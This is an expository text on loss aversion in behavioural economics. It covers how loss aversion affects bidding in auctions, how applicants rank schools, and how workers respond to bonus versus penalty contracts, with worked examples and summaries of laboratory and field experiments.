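An auction is a contest in which players bid money instead of spending effort, and in most auctions only the winner pays. In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. A second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, is the same, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid, but only the highest bidder gets the item.

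In a second-price auction, a standard bidder can't do better than bid what the item is worth to her. Suppose it is worth 50. Bidding 60 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60, and then she pays more than the item is worth. Bidding 40 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 40 and 50, and then she misses a chance to buy it for less than it is worth. Bidding her true value is therefore a dominant strategy, whatever her attitude to risk and however many rivals she has.

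### Bidding for money and bidding for objects

Lange and Ratan (2010), in *Multi-dimensional reference-dependent preferences in sealed-bid auctions*, showed that loss aversion can change bids when the prize is an object, even if it makes no difference when the prize is money. They assumed that a bidder's expectations adjust to her bid, because she commits to it before she learns the result.

Suppose a bidder has η = 1 and λ = 2, so her net loss weight δ is 1. The prize is worth 50 to her, and her only rival will bid either 40 or 80. She can bid less than 40 and be sure of losing, bid 50 and win only if he bids 40, or bid more than 80 and be sure of winning.

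If the prize is a voucher that the bidder can exchange for 50 in cash, only her net profit matters to her. When there is a 40% chance that her rival will bid 40, an honest bid gives her a 40% chance of a profit of 10, so her expected profit is 4. The risk of disappointment reduces the bid's value to her by 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 2.4, so the bid is still worth 1.6.

Now suppose the prize is a lamp, and she weighs gaining or losing it separately from gaining or losing money. Uncertainty about getting the lamp lowers the value of an honest bid by 0.4 × 0.6 × 50 = 12, and uncertainty about paying lowers it by 0.4 × 0.6 × 40 = 9.6. An honest bid is therefore worth 4 − 12 − 9.6 = −17.6 to her, so she would rather be sure of losing the auction.

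| Prize | Chance that he bids 40 | Bid below 40 | Bid 50 | Bid above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | 40% | 0 | 1.6 | −23.6 |
| Lamp | 40% | 0 | −17.6 | −23.6 |
| Voucher | 90% | 0 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Lamp | 90% | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

In both cases, an honest bid is best for the voucher but not for the lamp. When an honest bid has a 90% chance of winning the lamp, the bidder prefers to bid more than 80 to be certain of winning, even though she will sometimes have to pay 80 for a lamp worth 50.

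The voucher is different because winning it at a price of 50 leaves her with as much money as losing. Winning the lamp at that price feels different from losing, because she has a lamp and less money. Lange and Ratan found that bidders for vouchers bid their true value as long as δ is no more than 1. Bidders for objects bid less than their value if they are unlikely to win, and may bid more than it if they are likely to win. The bidder with the lowest value bids only (1 − δ) ÷ (1 + δ) of it, or 54% when δ is 0.3.

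In first-price auctions, loss aversion raises bids for vouchers and lowers most bids for objects. When the prize is a voucher, losing the auction means missing a profit, and a higher bid makes that profit smaller and so less painful to miss. When the prize is an object, a higher bid increases the money the bidder stands to lose. Suppose two bidders each have a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A bidder with a value of 60 would bid 30 without loss aversion. If δ is 1, she bids 40 for a voucher and 17 for an object.

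This matters because most laboratory auctions use vouchers or tokens, which let experimenters decide what the prize is worth to each bidder. In these auctions, when the format is first-price, people usually bid more than the standard theory predicts. Ratan (2010), in *Essays in Behavioral Economics*, fitted the model to experiments from the 1980s and found that a δ between 0.9 and 1.0 matched the bids best. But people with that δ would mostly underbid for a real object, so an economist who used the laboratory results to predict bids for furniture could wrongly expect overbidding. The problem is smaller for dealers who plan to resell what they buy, since they may think of the goods as money.

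The difference also affects which auction a seller should choose. The next table gives the seller's average revenue with the same two bidders and a δ of 1. Without loss aversion, all three auctions raise 33.3.

| Prize | Second-price | First-price | All-pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher | 33.3 | 44.4 | 33.3 |
| Object | 20.6 | 28.2 | 33.3 |

Bidders in an all-pay auction know exactly what they will pay, so the payment can't surprise them. For this reason, Eisenhuth and Ewers (2012), in *Auctions with Loss Averse Bidders*, and Lange and Ratan rank the all-pay auction as the best of the three for selling objects. The first-price auction is best for selling vouchers.

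### Becoming attached to the prize

A bidder who expects to win has more to lose than one who doesn't, so she has a stronger reason to raise her bid. Balzer and Rosato call this the attachment effect. In their model, bidders' expectations are fixed when they bid, and they are loss-averse about the item but not about money. If η is 1 and λ is 2, a small extra chance of winning is worth 25% more to a bidder who expected to win half the time than to a bidder who values the item equally but expected to lose.

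Bidders' attachment to the item could make English auctions less profitable than second-price ones. In the standard theory, the two raise the same amount when each bidder knows what the item is worth to her, because that value is the most she will bid in either. Jonas von Wangenheim showed that this no longer holds if bidders are loss-averse and update their expectations as the price rises. When the price nears a bidder's limit and a rival is still bidding, she has little hope of winning, so she feels little attachment to the item. In a second-price auction, she chooses her bid while she is still hopeful. She might plan to bid aggressively in the English auction too, to protect herself from swings in her hopes, but she may not carry out that plan once her hopes have fallen.

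*English versus Vickrey Auctions with Loss*, an early version of this work, notes that instant updating may be more realistic in some auctions than in others because prices can rise at very different speeds. If Heffetz is right that expectations take time to sink in, bidders in a fast English auction may still feel attached to the item when the price reaches their limit.

Attachment also affects the best reserve price, the lowest price a seller will accept. A reserve price makes some bidders pay more but excludes others, who then have no hope of winning and so don't become attached. Balzer and Rosato found that a seller should therefore exclude fewer loss-averse bidders than standard ones. Suppose there are two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. She should exclude standard bidders with values below 50, but loss-averse bidders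 only if their values are below about 44, when η is 1 and λ is 2. The reserve price would still be higher for loss-averse bidders, at about 88 instead of 50, because in this model they count the item's value twice and the payment once.

The seller can do even better by keeping the reserve price secret and choosing it at random. A small chance of a very low reserve gives every bidder some hope of winning, which makes them a little attached to the item. Offering the item at a lower price if nobody meets the reserve also gives bidders hope. Under standard theory, sellers should rule out such offers because they encourage people to bid less.

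Sellers use secret reserve prices, for example in French timber auctions and house sales in Queensland. But other theories can also explain them. If buyers are risk-averse and don't know how much the seller values the item, a secret reserve price may be best even without loss aversion.

### Do people bid differently for real objects?

Banerji and Gupta (2014), in *Detection, Identification, and Estimation of Loss Aversion*, tested whether people bid less when they are less likely to win. Subjects bid for a bar of dark chocolate against a randomly drawn price, which they paid if they won, as in the mug experiment that Ariely and colleagues described. Some faced a wider range of prices than others, so the same bid was less likely to win for them.

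*Do Auction Bids Betray Expectations-Based Reference Dependent Preferences?*, the working-paper version, explains that the range of prices shouldn't matter to a standard bidder or to one who measures losses from the status quo. But subjects who faced the wider range bid less, and Banerji and Gupta estimated δ at 0.283 (standard error 0.08). With that δ, a bidder who values an item at 50 should bid about 40 if prices range from 0 to 100, but only 33 if they range from 0 to 200.

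In the mug experiment, by contrast, people offered more when a high price was especially likely, perhaps because they took the likely price as a sign of what the mug was worth. That reasoning would have led those of Banerji and Gupta's subjects who faced the wider range to bid more, so it can't explain why they bid less.

Rosato and Tymula (2019), in *Loss Aversion and Competition in Vickrey Auctions*, had 192 people in Sydney bid against real rivals in second-price auctions. The prizes were three products, such as a hoodie or cinema tickets, and a cash voucher worth between $1 and $30 (Australian). Each person had $30 to spend and bid for every prize three times, in groups of 3, 6 and 12. They got no feedback between auctions, and only one auction counted for payment.

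| Prize | Average bid, 3 bidders | 6 bidders | 12 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | $16.51 | $16.21 | $15.42 |
| Voucher | $15.32 | $15.66 | $15.31 |

The average bid for an object was about $1.10 lower with 12 bidders than with 3 (standard error $0.24), while the average bid for a voucher barely changed. Lange and Ratan's theory predicts this pattern if people weigh objects and money separately.

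Risk aversion can't explain it, because even a risk-averse bidder in a second-price auction does best by bidding what the prize is worth to them, whatever others bid. People who enjoy winning, or who dislike seeing others win, might bid more than that, but they would also do so for vouchers, and the number of rivals wouldn't matter. People who are unsure what a product is worth might bid less against more rivals, because beating 11 people is a stronger sign of having overestimated it than beating fewer. Rosato and Tymula tried to rule this out by telling half the subjects that their rivals were bidding for unknown products. Bids for a mug and a T-shirt still fell with more rivals, although the effect for the T-shirt was only weakly significant and there was no clear effect for cinema tickets.

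Mistakes were common. Only about a third of voucher bids equalled the voucher's value, even though everyone had passed a test on the rules. Random mistakes wouldn't make bids fall only for objects, and the fall was about twice as large when Rosato and Tymula excluded people who had bid too much for vouchers. But researchers can't always separate mistakes from loss aversion. *Loss aversion and learning to bid* (Dittrich, Güth and colleagues, 2012) found that loss aversion affected how people learned from earlier auctions, and that this effect varied between people.

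Bids also fell less than we would expect. If people's values were spread evenly, a δ of 0.283 would reduce the average bid by about 25% as the number of bidders rose from 3 to 12, but the actual fall was about 7%. In 166 cases, a person bid less for an object with 12 bidders than with 3, but in 152 cases the person bid more. The average fell because the decreases were larger. Some of this variation fits the theory, since loss-averse people with high values may bid more when competition increases, and so may gain-seekers with low values. But about 11% of subjects changed their bids in ways that the theory can't explain.

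Eisenhuth and Ewers (later published as Eisenhuth and Grunewald) got a result that conflicts more directly with the idea that bidders evaluate objects and money separately. They put 192 people in Bonn into groups of three. Half bid for sums of up to €3, and half bid for a cup with a blackboard surface that the researchers had bought for €1.75.

| Prize | Revenue, first-price | Revenue, all-pay | Zero bids, first-price | Zero bids, all-pay |
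|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €1.70 | €1.52 | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| Cup | €2.63 | €1.50 | 8.3% | 39.6% |

The first-price auction raised more than the all-pay auction both when subjects bid for money and when they bid for a cup, although the theory predicts the reverse for the cup if people weigh it separately from money. Eisenhuth and Ewers suggest that their subjects considered only the net benefit, even when bidding for the cup. Using the bids for money, they estimated that losses counted 1.42 times as much as gains in gain-loss utility, which gives a δ of 0.42 if η is 1.

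Another explanation is that people hate paying for nothing. If they measure losses from the money they had before the auction, an all-pay bid may feel like a loss whenever they don't win, which could explain why so many bid zero. In an earlier experiment, Noussair and Silver found that an all-pay auction for money raised more than first-price auctions in other studies, but their subjects started with nearly seven times as much money as the subjects in those studies.

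Risk aversion remains a serious alternative explanation for the high bids in first-price auctions for vouchers. A risk-averse bidder gives up some profit to improve her chance of winning, and a loss-averse bidder trying to avoid disappointment bids in much the same way. Ratan notes that many economists doubt risk aversion is the whole explanation, because bidders would have to be very risk-averse. Spite can't be the whole explanation, since people also bid high against computers. But the estimates of loss aversion were lower when people bid against computers, so spite may account for some of the high bids against people.

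### Leaving a school off the list

Dreyfuss and colleagues studied deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning school places. In effect, it gives each applicant the highest school on her list that would admit her, given everyone else's lists. Listing a popular school first can't hurt her chances elsewhere, so an applicant with standard preferences should rank schools honestly.

Suppose an applicant values a popular school at 100 and her local school at 60. She has a 10% chance of getting into the popular school and is certain of a place at the local one. If she lists both honestly, she gets 64 on average, but the risk of disappointment lowers this by δ × 0.1 × 0.9 × 40 = 3.6δ. If δ is above 1.11, she prefers to leave out the popular school and get 60 for certain. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, show that an applicant who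 is sure of a fallback will leave out a better school if her chance of getting in is below 1 − 1/δ, which is 50% when δ is 2.

Their example with two schools shows how an applicant's best list changes as loss aversion increases. The popular school is worth 100 to her, the other school 30, and no place 0. If she ranks them honestly, she has an 8% chance of getting into the popular school and a 36% chance of getting into the other. This is how she values each list:

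| δ | Honest ranking | Popular school second | Popular school left out | No schools listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −6.4 | −2.9 | −2.0 | 0 |

As δ rises, she first moves the popular school down her list, then drops it, and finally doesn't apply at all. A less qualified but more confident applicant may then get a place she could have had.

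Meisner and von Wangenheim prove that if a dishonest ranking is strictly best for a loss-averse applicant, it must move her favourite school out of first place. They compared this prediction with a 2017 experiment by Shengwu Li, in which people ranked four prizes worth up to $1.25. Each person had a priority score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores had first claim on the prizes. About 71% of the rankings were honest. Only seven of the 23 possible dishonest rankings fit the theory, but they made up 57% of the dishonest rankings submitted.

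People with low scores, who were least likely to get the best prizes, ranked the prizes honestly less often, as the theory predicts. At the lowest score, 61% of rankings were honest, compared with 91% at the highest. But carelessness could produce the same pattern, because people with the lowest score would probably get the worst prize whatever they wrote. The most common dishonest ranking at that score was a complete reversal of the true order.

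When participants instead took turns choosing a prize, the share of games with the wrong outcome fell from 36% to 7%. Li attributes this to people seeing more easily that they should take the best prize left. Loss aversion predicts the same improvement, because nobody has to choose before knowing which prizes are available. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that overconfident people were more likely to rank honestly, which is harder to explain by confusion alone but makes sense if they were less worried about rejection.

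Carelessness is a less convincing explanation when the stakes are high. Some applicants to Hungarian colleges pass up a chance of free tuition by how they rank their options. Shorrer and Sóvágó estimated that between 12% and 19% of these mistakes turned out to be costly, and that those cost $3,000 to $3,500 on average. Applicants may still misunderstand the system, and Meisner and von Wangenheim think confusion and loss aversion both contribute.

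How loss-averse applicants must be to rank schools dishonestly depends on how they compare schools. In Meisner and von Wangenheim's model, schools differ only in how much each is worth, so dishonest rankings require a δ above 1. Estimates of 0.28 and 0.42 from auctions suggest that most people would rank honestly. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin instead treat each school as a separate good, like the lamp and the money. In the example with the local school, the applicant would then feel the uncertainty about each place separately, which would lower her expected utility by δ × 0.1 × 0.9 × (100 + 60) = 14.4δ. She would leave out the popular school if δ were above 0.28. Meisner and von Wangenheim think the truth lies between the two approaches, since applicants can compare schools in some respects but not others.

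## Do penalties make people work harder than bonuses?

An employment contract is also a game, in which the employer sets the pay and the worker then decides whether to accept the job and how hard to work. If workers are loss-averse, an employer may get more effort for the same money by describing part of the pay as something they could lose. Laboratory experiments have often found this effect, but it has averaged close to zero in field experiments.

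### Two contracts with the same pay

Suppose a bonus contract pays 100, plus 20 if the worker meets a target. A penalty contract pays 120, minus 20 if she misses it. Under either contract, she gets 120 for meeting the target and 100 for missing it. She can choose any probability p of meeting the target, at an effort cost of 25p². She will raise p until her marginal effort cost, 50p, equals how much more she values meeting the target than missing it.

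Without loss aversion, that difference is 20 under both contracts, so she chooses a p of 40%. Now suppose she has a λ of 2 and no curvature, and uses the first figure in the contract as her reference point. The bonus is a gain of 20, so she still chooses 40%. But the penalty feels like a loss of 40, so she chooses 80% under the penalty contract.

The wording affects the worker's choice only if it changes her reference point. If she counts from 100 under both contracts, she chooses 40% under both, and if she counts from 120 under both, she chooses 80%. The wording also has no effect if her reference point is what she expects to be paid, because a worker who understands the contracts expects the same payments from each. If those expectations adjust to her effort and the net loss weight δ is 0.5, she chooses 33% under both.

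Penalties can also make the job less attractive. This is how the two contracts compare when the worker counts from the first figure in each:

| | Bonus contract | Penalty contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the target | 40% | 80% |
| Average pay | 108 | 116 |
| Cost of effort | 4 | 16 |
| Average extra pain from losses | 0 | 4 |
| Value to the worker | 104 | 96 |

If she foresees all this and has another offer worth 100 to her, she will accept the bonus contract and refuse the penalty contract. To make the penalty contract as attractive as the bonus contract, the employer would have to add 8 to her pay whatever the result, which brings her average pay to 124. A bonus of 40 on top of a base salary of 88 would produce the same effort and be just as attractive to her, but would cost the employer 120 on average. The extra 4 under the penalty contract compensates her for the pain of losing.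 A penalty therefore saves money mainly when workers don't foresee how they will feel about it, or when the employer can't lower the base salary.

### Why a single bonus can be best

In 2007, the economists David de Meza and David Webb used loss aversion to explain why firms often reward success without penalizing failure. They showed that paying the same amount over a range of results can be best, although standard theory usually predicts that pay rises steadily with performance.

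Herweg, Muller and Weinschenk (2010) concluded in *Binary Payment Schemes* that when workers judge their pay against what they expected, the best contract has only two levels of pay, even if the employer can measure performance in great detail. Each additional level gives workers another way to be disappointed without adding much incentive.

Suppose an employer grades work as poor, fair or good, and a worker has a δ of 0.5. She has an 80% chance of getting at least a fair grade and a 50% chance of getting a good one. A little more effort would raise the first chance by 3 percentage points and the second by 5. The employer could pay a bonus for either grade, or a smaller bonus for each. The next table shows the effect of a bonus of 10.

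| Bonus of 10 for | Value to her of the extra effort | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| At least a fair grade | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| A good grade | 0.50 | 1.25 |

Suppose the employer must make the extra effort worth 1 to the worker. A bonus for at least a fair grade would have to be about 26 and would cause disappointment worth 2.05. A bonus for a good grade would have to be 20 and would cause disappointment worth 2.50. Any combination of the two would cause disappointment between these amounts, so the employer does best to offer only the bonus for at least a fair grade. This assumes that each extra dollar of bonus is worth the same to the worker. If each extra dollar were worth less than the last, spreading the money over several grades could be better.

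Loss aversion may also give employers a reason to pay people for their colleagues' success. Daido and Murooka show that when a project is hard, team pay can spread losses among workers by partly compensating those who fail. Suppose two workers each have an independent 20% chance of success and a δ of 1.2. With a personal bonus of 100, one more percentage point of success is worth only 0.28 to a worker, because it also raises her hopes and makes failure more disappointing. Paying each worker 53 whenever at least one succeeds gives her the same incentive. This lowers the employer's average cost per worker from 20 to 19 and each worker's expected disappointment from 19.2 to 14.7.

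This could explain why firms sometimes pay bonuses to employees who performed badly. But in this example the team bonus has an advantage only if δ is above 1, and in that case the theory also predicts that people will refuse some free chances of winning money.

### A factory, a school district and an online task

Hossain and List (2009), in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, tested the two kinds of contract on 165 workers at a Chinese electronics company. Some workers got a letter promising 80 yuan (about $12) for each week they met a production target. Others got a letter promising extra pay that would fall by 80 yuan for each week they missed the target. The 80 yuan was more than a fifth of even the best-paid worker's weekly salary. Both groups received any extra pay at the same time, so only the wording differed.

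Teams produced about 1% more with the penalty wording than with the bonus wording. Each team tried both for four weeks. The difference didn't fade during that time, and the penalty wording didn't lead to more defects. The wording had no reliable effect on 21 inspectors who worked individually. Hossain and List suggest that team members may have worried about costing their colleagues money, and that a team is more likely than an individual to include someone who is very loss-averse.

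Having an incentive mattered much more than whether it was worded as a bonus or a penalty. With either kind of incentive, output rose in seven of the eight groups of workers, by up to 18%.

*Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2022) tested paying bonuses in advance. Teachers in Chicago Heights, Illinois, could earn up to $8,000 a year depending on how much their students improved compared with similar students at other schools. Some received the full bonus at the end of the year. Others received $4,000 near the start of the year and had to return part of it if their students did worse than average, but received more if their students did better.

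| | Effect on math scores, payment at the end | Effect on math scores, payment in advance |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.100 | 0.234 |
| Second year | No effect | No effect |
| Both years together | 0.051 | 0.124 |

The effects are in standard deviations of student scores, relative to students whose teachers had no incentive. In the first year, the difference between the two kinds of payment was close to statistically significant (p = 0.051). For both years combined, the standard errors are about 0.06, so the evidence for a difference is weak. *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, reported gains of between 0.201 and 0.398 from advance payment.

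The second year was a poorer test, because teachers and students had moved between groups and many teachers in the control group had received incentives the year before. But Fryer and colleagues accept that the first-year result may not replicate.

*What Motivates Effort* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) used a simpler task. Online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. One group could earn 40 cents extra by scoring at least 2,000 points. A second group read that they would get 40 cents extra but would lose it if they scored below 2,000. A third could earn 80 cents for the same score. Each group had about 550 people.

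The third group lets DellaVigna and Pope estimate loss aversion from effort. In their model, reaching the target is worth (1 + η) × 40 with the bonus wording and (1 + ηλ) × 40 with the penalty wording. If people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains overall, a 40-cent penalty should motivate them as much as an 80-cent bonus. The 208 academics who forecast the results expected roughly this, and DellaVigna and Pope found that effort largely matched the prediction. However, the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

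Both results are possible because pay had little effect on how fast people pressed the keys. In other versions of the task, raising the rate from 1 cent to 10 cents per 100 points increased output by only 7%. If doubling the reward has about a third of the effect of multiplying it by ten, a λ of 2 should add only about 40 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 125 points or more, so it can't rule out ordinary loss aversion. The results suggest that when workers barely respond to more money, an employer will gain little by describing pay in terms of penalties instead of bonuses.

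### How large is the effect?

*The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) describes a gap between laboratory and field results in earlier research. Ferraro and Tracy documented this gap in a 2022 meta-analysis of 26 experiments, 21 of which found that people did better with penalties than with equivalent bonuses.

| Type of experiment | Average effect of penalties, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
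|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Laboratory methods used in the field | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| All | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.27 |

An effect of 0.33 standard deviations would move a typical worker from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd, while an effect of 0.02 would move her only to about the 51st.

Ferraro and Tracy suspect that selective publication explains much of the gap. The median laboratory experiment had only 114 subjects. If they are split evenly between two contracts, the estimated effect has to be at least about 0.37 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so selecting significant results for publication would favour large estimates. A statistical correction for missing studies reduced the average effect in laboratory experiments to 0.02 standard deviations.

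The correction assumes that missing studies caused the lopsided results, but a real difference between laboratory and field studies could have caused them too, because most of the small studies took place in laboratories. The corrected estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.23.

Ferraro and Tracy therefore ran a larger laboratory experiment with 268 students in Atlanta. The students counted the ones in grids of zeros and ones, and could take short paid breaks. In one four-minute round, they earned 25 cents for each correct grid, up to 100 grids. In another, they got $25 in cash at the start and had to return 25 cents for each grid short of 100.

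Students completed an average of 30.2 grids with the penalty and 29.3 with the bonus. The difference was statistically significant but only 3%, or 0.12 standard deviations. Nobody completed more than 50 grids, so everyone facing the penalty had to return at least half of the $25. Students who realized this early may never have thought of the full amount as theirs, which would have weakened the effect. A target within reach might have been a better test of loss aversion.

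### When penalties backfire

Pierce and colleagues ran a much larger field experiment with 294 car dealers in the United States. The manufacturer set separate targets for two groups of models and paid dealers a large bonus each month for each group whose sales were at least 10% above its target. For an average dealer, selling the car that reached the threshold was worth about $22,300 in one group and $12,000 in the other. These lump-sum bonuses resemble the ones in Herweg and colleagues' theory, although Pierce and colleagues note that firms often choose such schemes because they are easy to understand.

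For four months, 140 of the dealers received their bonuses at the start of each month and had to return the money if they missed the threshold. The other 154 received them afterwards as usual. The dealers paid in advance sold 2.31 fewer cars a month than expected from the change in the other dealers' sales, a fall of about 3.8%. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.08), but it suggests that any benefit was small at most. Paying early also amounted to an interest-free loan from the manufacturer.

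Pierce and colleagues explain the fall by noting that loss aversion motivates people to avoid losses, which may not mean working harder. Suppose a dealer makes $1,500 profit on each car and can earn a $20,000 bonus on one group of models. By concentrating on that group, the dealer would sell two fewer cars overall but increase the chance of getting the bonus by 10 percentage points. The extra chance is worth $2,000 as a gain, which is less than the $3,000 in lost profit. But to a dealer with a λ of 2 who already has the money, the extra chance is worth $4,000. The dealer then concentrates on that group, and the manufacturer sells fewer cars.

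The sales figures fit this explanation fairly well. Sales of the models with the smaller bonus fell by about 15%. Average sales of the models with the larger bonus barely changed, but fewer dealers ended the month just short of the threshold. Some sold enough extra cars to pass it, while others finished far below it, perhaps because they had given up on that bonus and tried for the other one instead.

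In Pierce and colleagues' model, a penalty can't reduce average output if the worker's options can be ranked so that each step up gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of output. Most laboratory tasks are like this, since the only way to avoid a loss is to count more grids or press more keys. In many real jobs, people can also take fewer risks, shift sales from one month to another or neglect one task for another.

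This can't explain all of the gap between laboratory and field results. Work in the Chinese factory was repetitive and the workers had few ways to manipulate the results, but the effect was still only about 1% for teams and unclear for individuals. Very strong existing incentives may also leave less room for improvement. The car dealers already had thousands of dollars at stake on a single sale before anyone changed the timing.

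Penalties may work partly for reasons other than loss aversion. Brooks, Stremitzer and Tontrup (2012), in *Framing Contracts*, found that people took the penalty wording to mean that meeting the target was normal, and tried to live up to that. They also found signs that people felt they owned a bonus they hadn't yet received. A message about what is normal might have more effect on a student doing an unfamiliar task than on an employee who already knows what the employer expects. If so, we would expect penalties to have larger effects in the laboratory than in the workplace, even if students and employees were equally loss-averse.

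### Do workers avoid penalty contracts?

The example at the start implies that workers who understand their own loss aversion will prefer the bonus contract. Two experiments found the opposite. Imas, Sadoff and Samek asked 85 people how much they would pay for the chance to earn a T-shirt by doing a task. Participants offered an average of $2.54 when they would get the shirt first and lose it if they failed, and $1.76 when they would get it only after succeeding. In 2018, de Quidt offered 687 online workers either a bonus contract or an equivalent penalty contract, and the acceptance rate was 11 percentage points higher for the penalty contract.

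Imas and colleagues suggest that people use penalties to make themselves work. Suppose a worker is choosing between the two contracts above, but her effort costs only 10p² and feels twice as costly when the time comes to work. She then meets the target half the time with the bonus and always with the penalty. After subtracting the true cost of effort, the bonus contract is worth 107.5 to her and the penalty contract 110. She never suffers the loss, so she is right to choose the penalty. But if she still had a substantial chance of missing the target, the pain of losing could outweigh the benefit of working harder.

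In *Toward an Understanding of the Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Bulte, List and van Soest give a similar explanation for the results of an experiment with 1,000 workers in Uganda. Penalty contracts increased output, and the estimated harm to workers' wellbeing was modest.

People may also accept penalty contracts without fully understanding them. A contract of 120 minus a possible penalty looks more generous than one of 100 plus a possible bonus. Ferraro and Tracy suggest that some people may have wanted to try an unfamiliar kind of contract. They add that a few people who strongly prefer penalties can raise the average willingness to pay, so the average may not reflect what most people want.

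In one experiment, students chose a contract after trying both. Two-thirds preferred the bonus contract, 22% preferred the penalty contract and 13% had no preference. In another laboratory experiment, by Gonzalez, Hoffman and Moser, 80% of subjects chose the bonus contract in more than 90% of the rounds. Brownback and Sadoff found that college instructors also preferred bonuses, but viewed penalties more favourably after experiencing them.

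These results seem more relevant to long-term jobs than a single choice about an unfamiliar contract. People who don't mind a penalty clause when they start a job may feel differently after it costs them money. Van der Stede and colleagues studied factory workers whose contracts included both bonuses and penalties, and found that workers were more likely to quit after receiving a penalty.

About 90% of the teachers in Chicago Heights joined the incentive programme, but this is weak evidence of whether they liked penalties, because they signed up before learning whether they would be paid in advance, and any reward was on top of their normal salary. Only 24% of the car dealers invited to try advance payment agreed. According to the manufacturer and the dealers, many of the others wanted to avoid the extra accounting, so their reluctance isn't clear evidence of loss aversion either.

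The students who chose penalties in Ferraro and Tracy's experiment seemed to benefit from them. They completed about 3.5 more grids with the penalty than with the bonus, while the other students' output hardly changed. With the bonus, the students who chose penalties had completed 2.6 fewer grids than the others, so the penalty mainly helped them catch up. This fits the idea that some people use penalties to overcome a lack of self-control.

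An employer who offered only penalty contracts would therefore risk putting off most applicants without attracting more productive ones. Letting workers choose their contract would avoid this, but Ferraro and Tracy think the cost of running two pay systems could easily exceed the value of the extra work.
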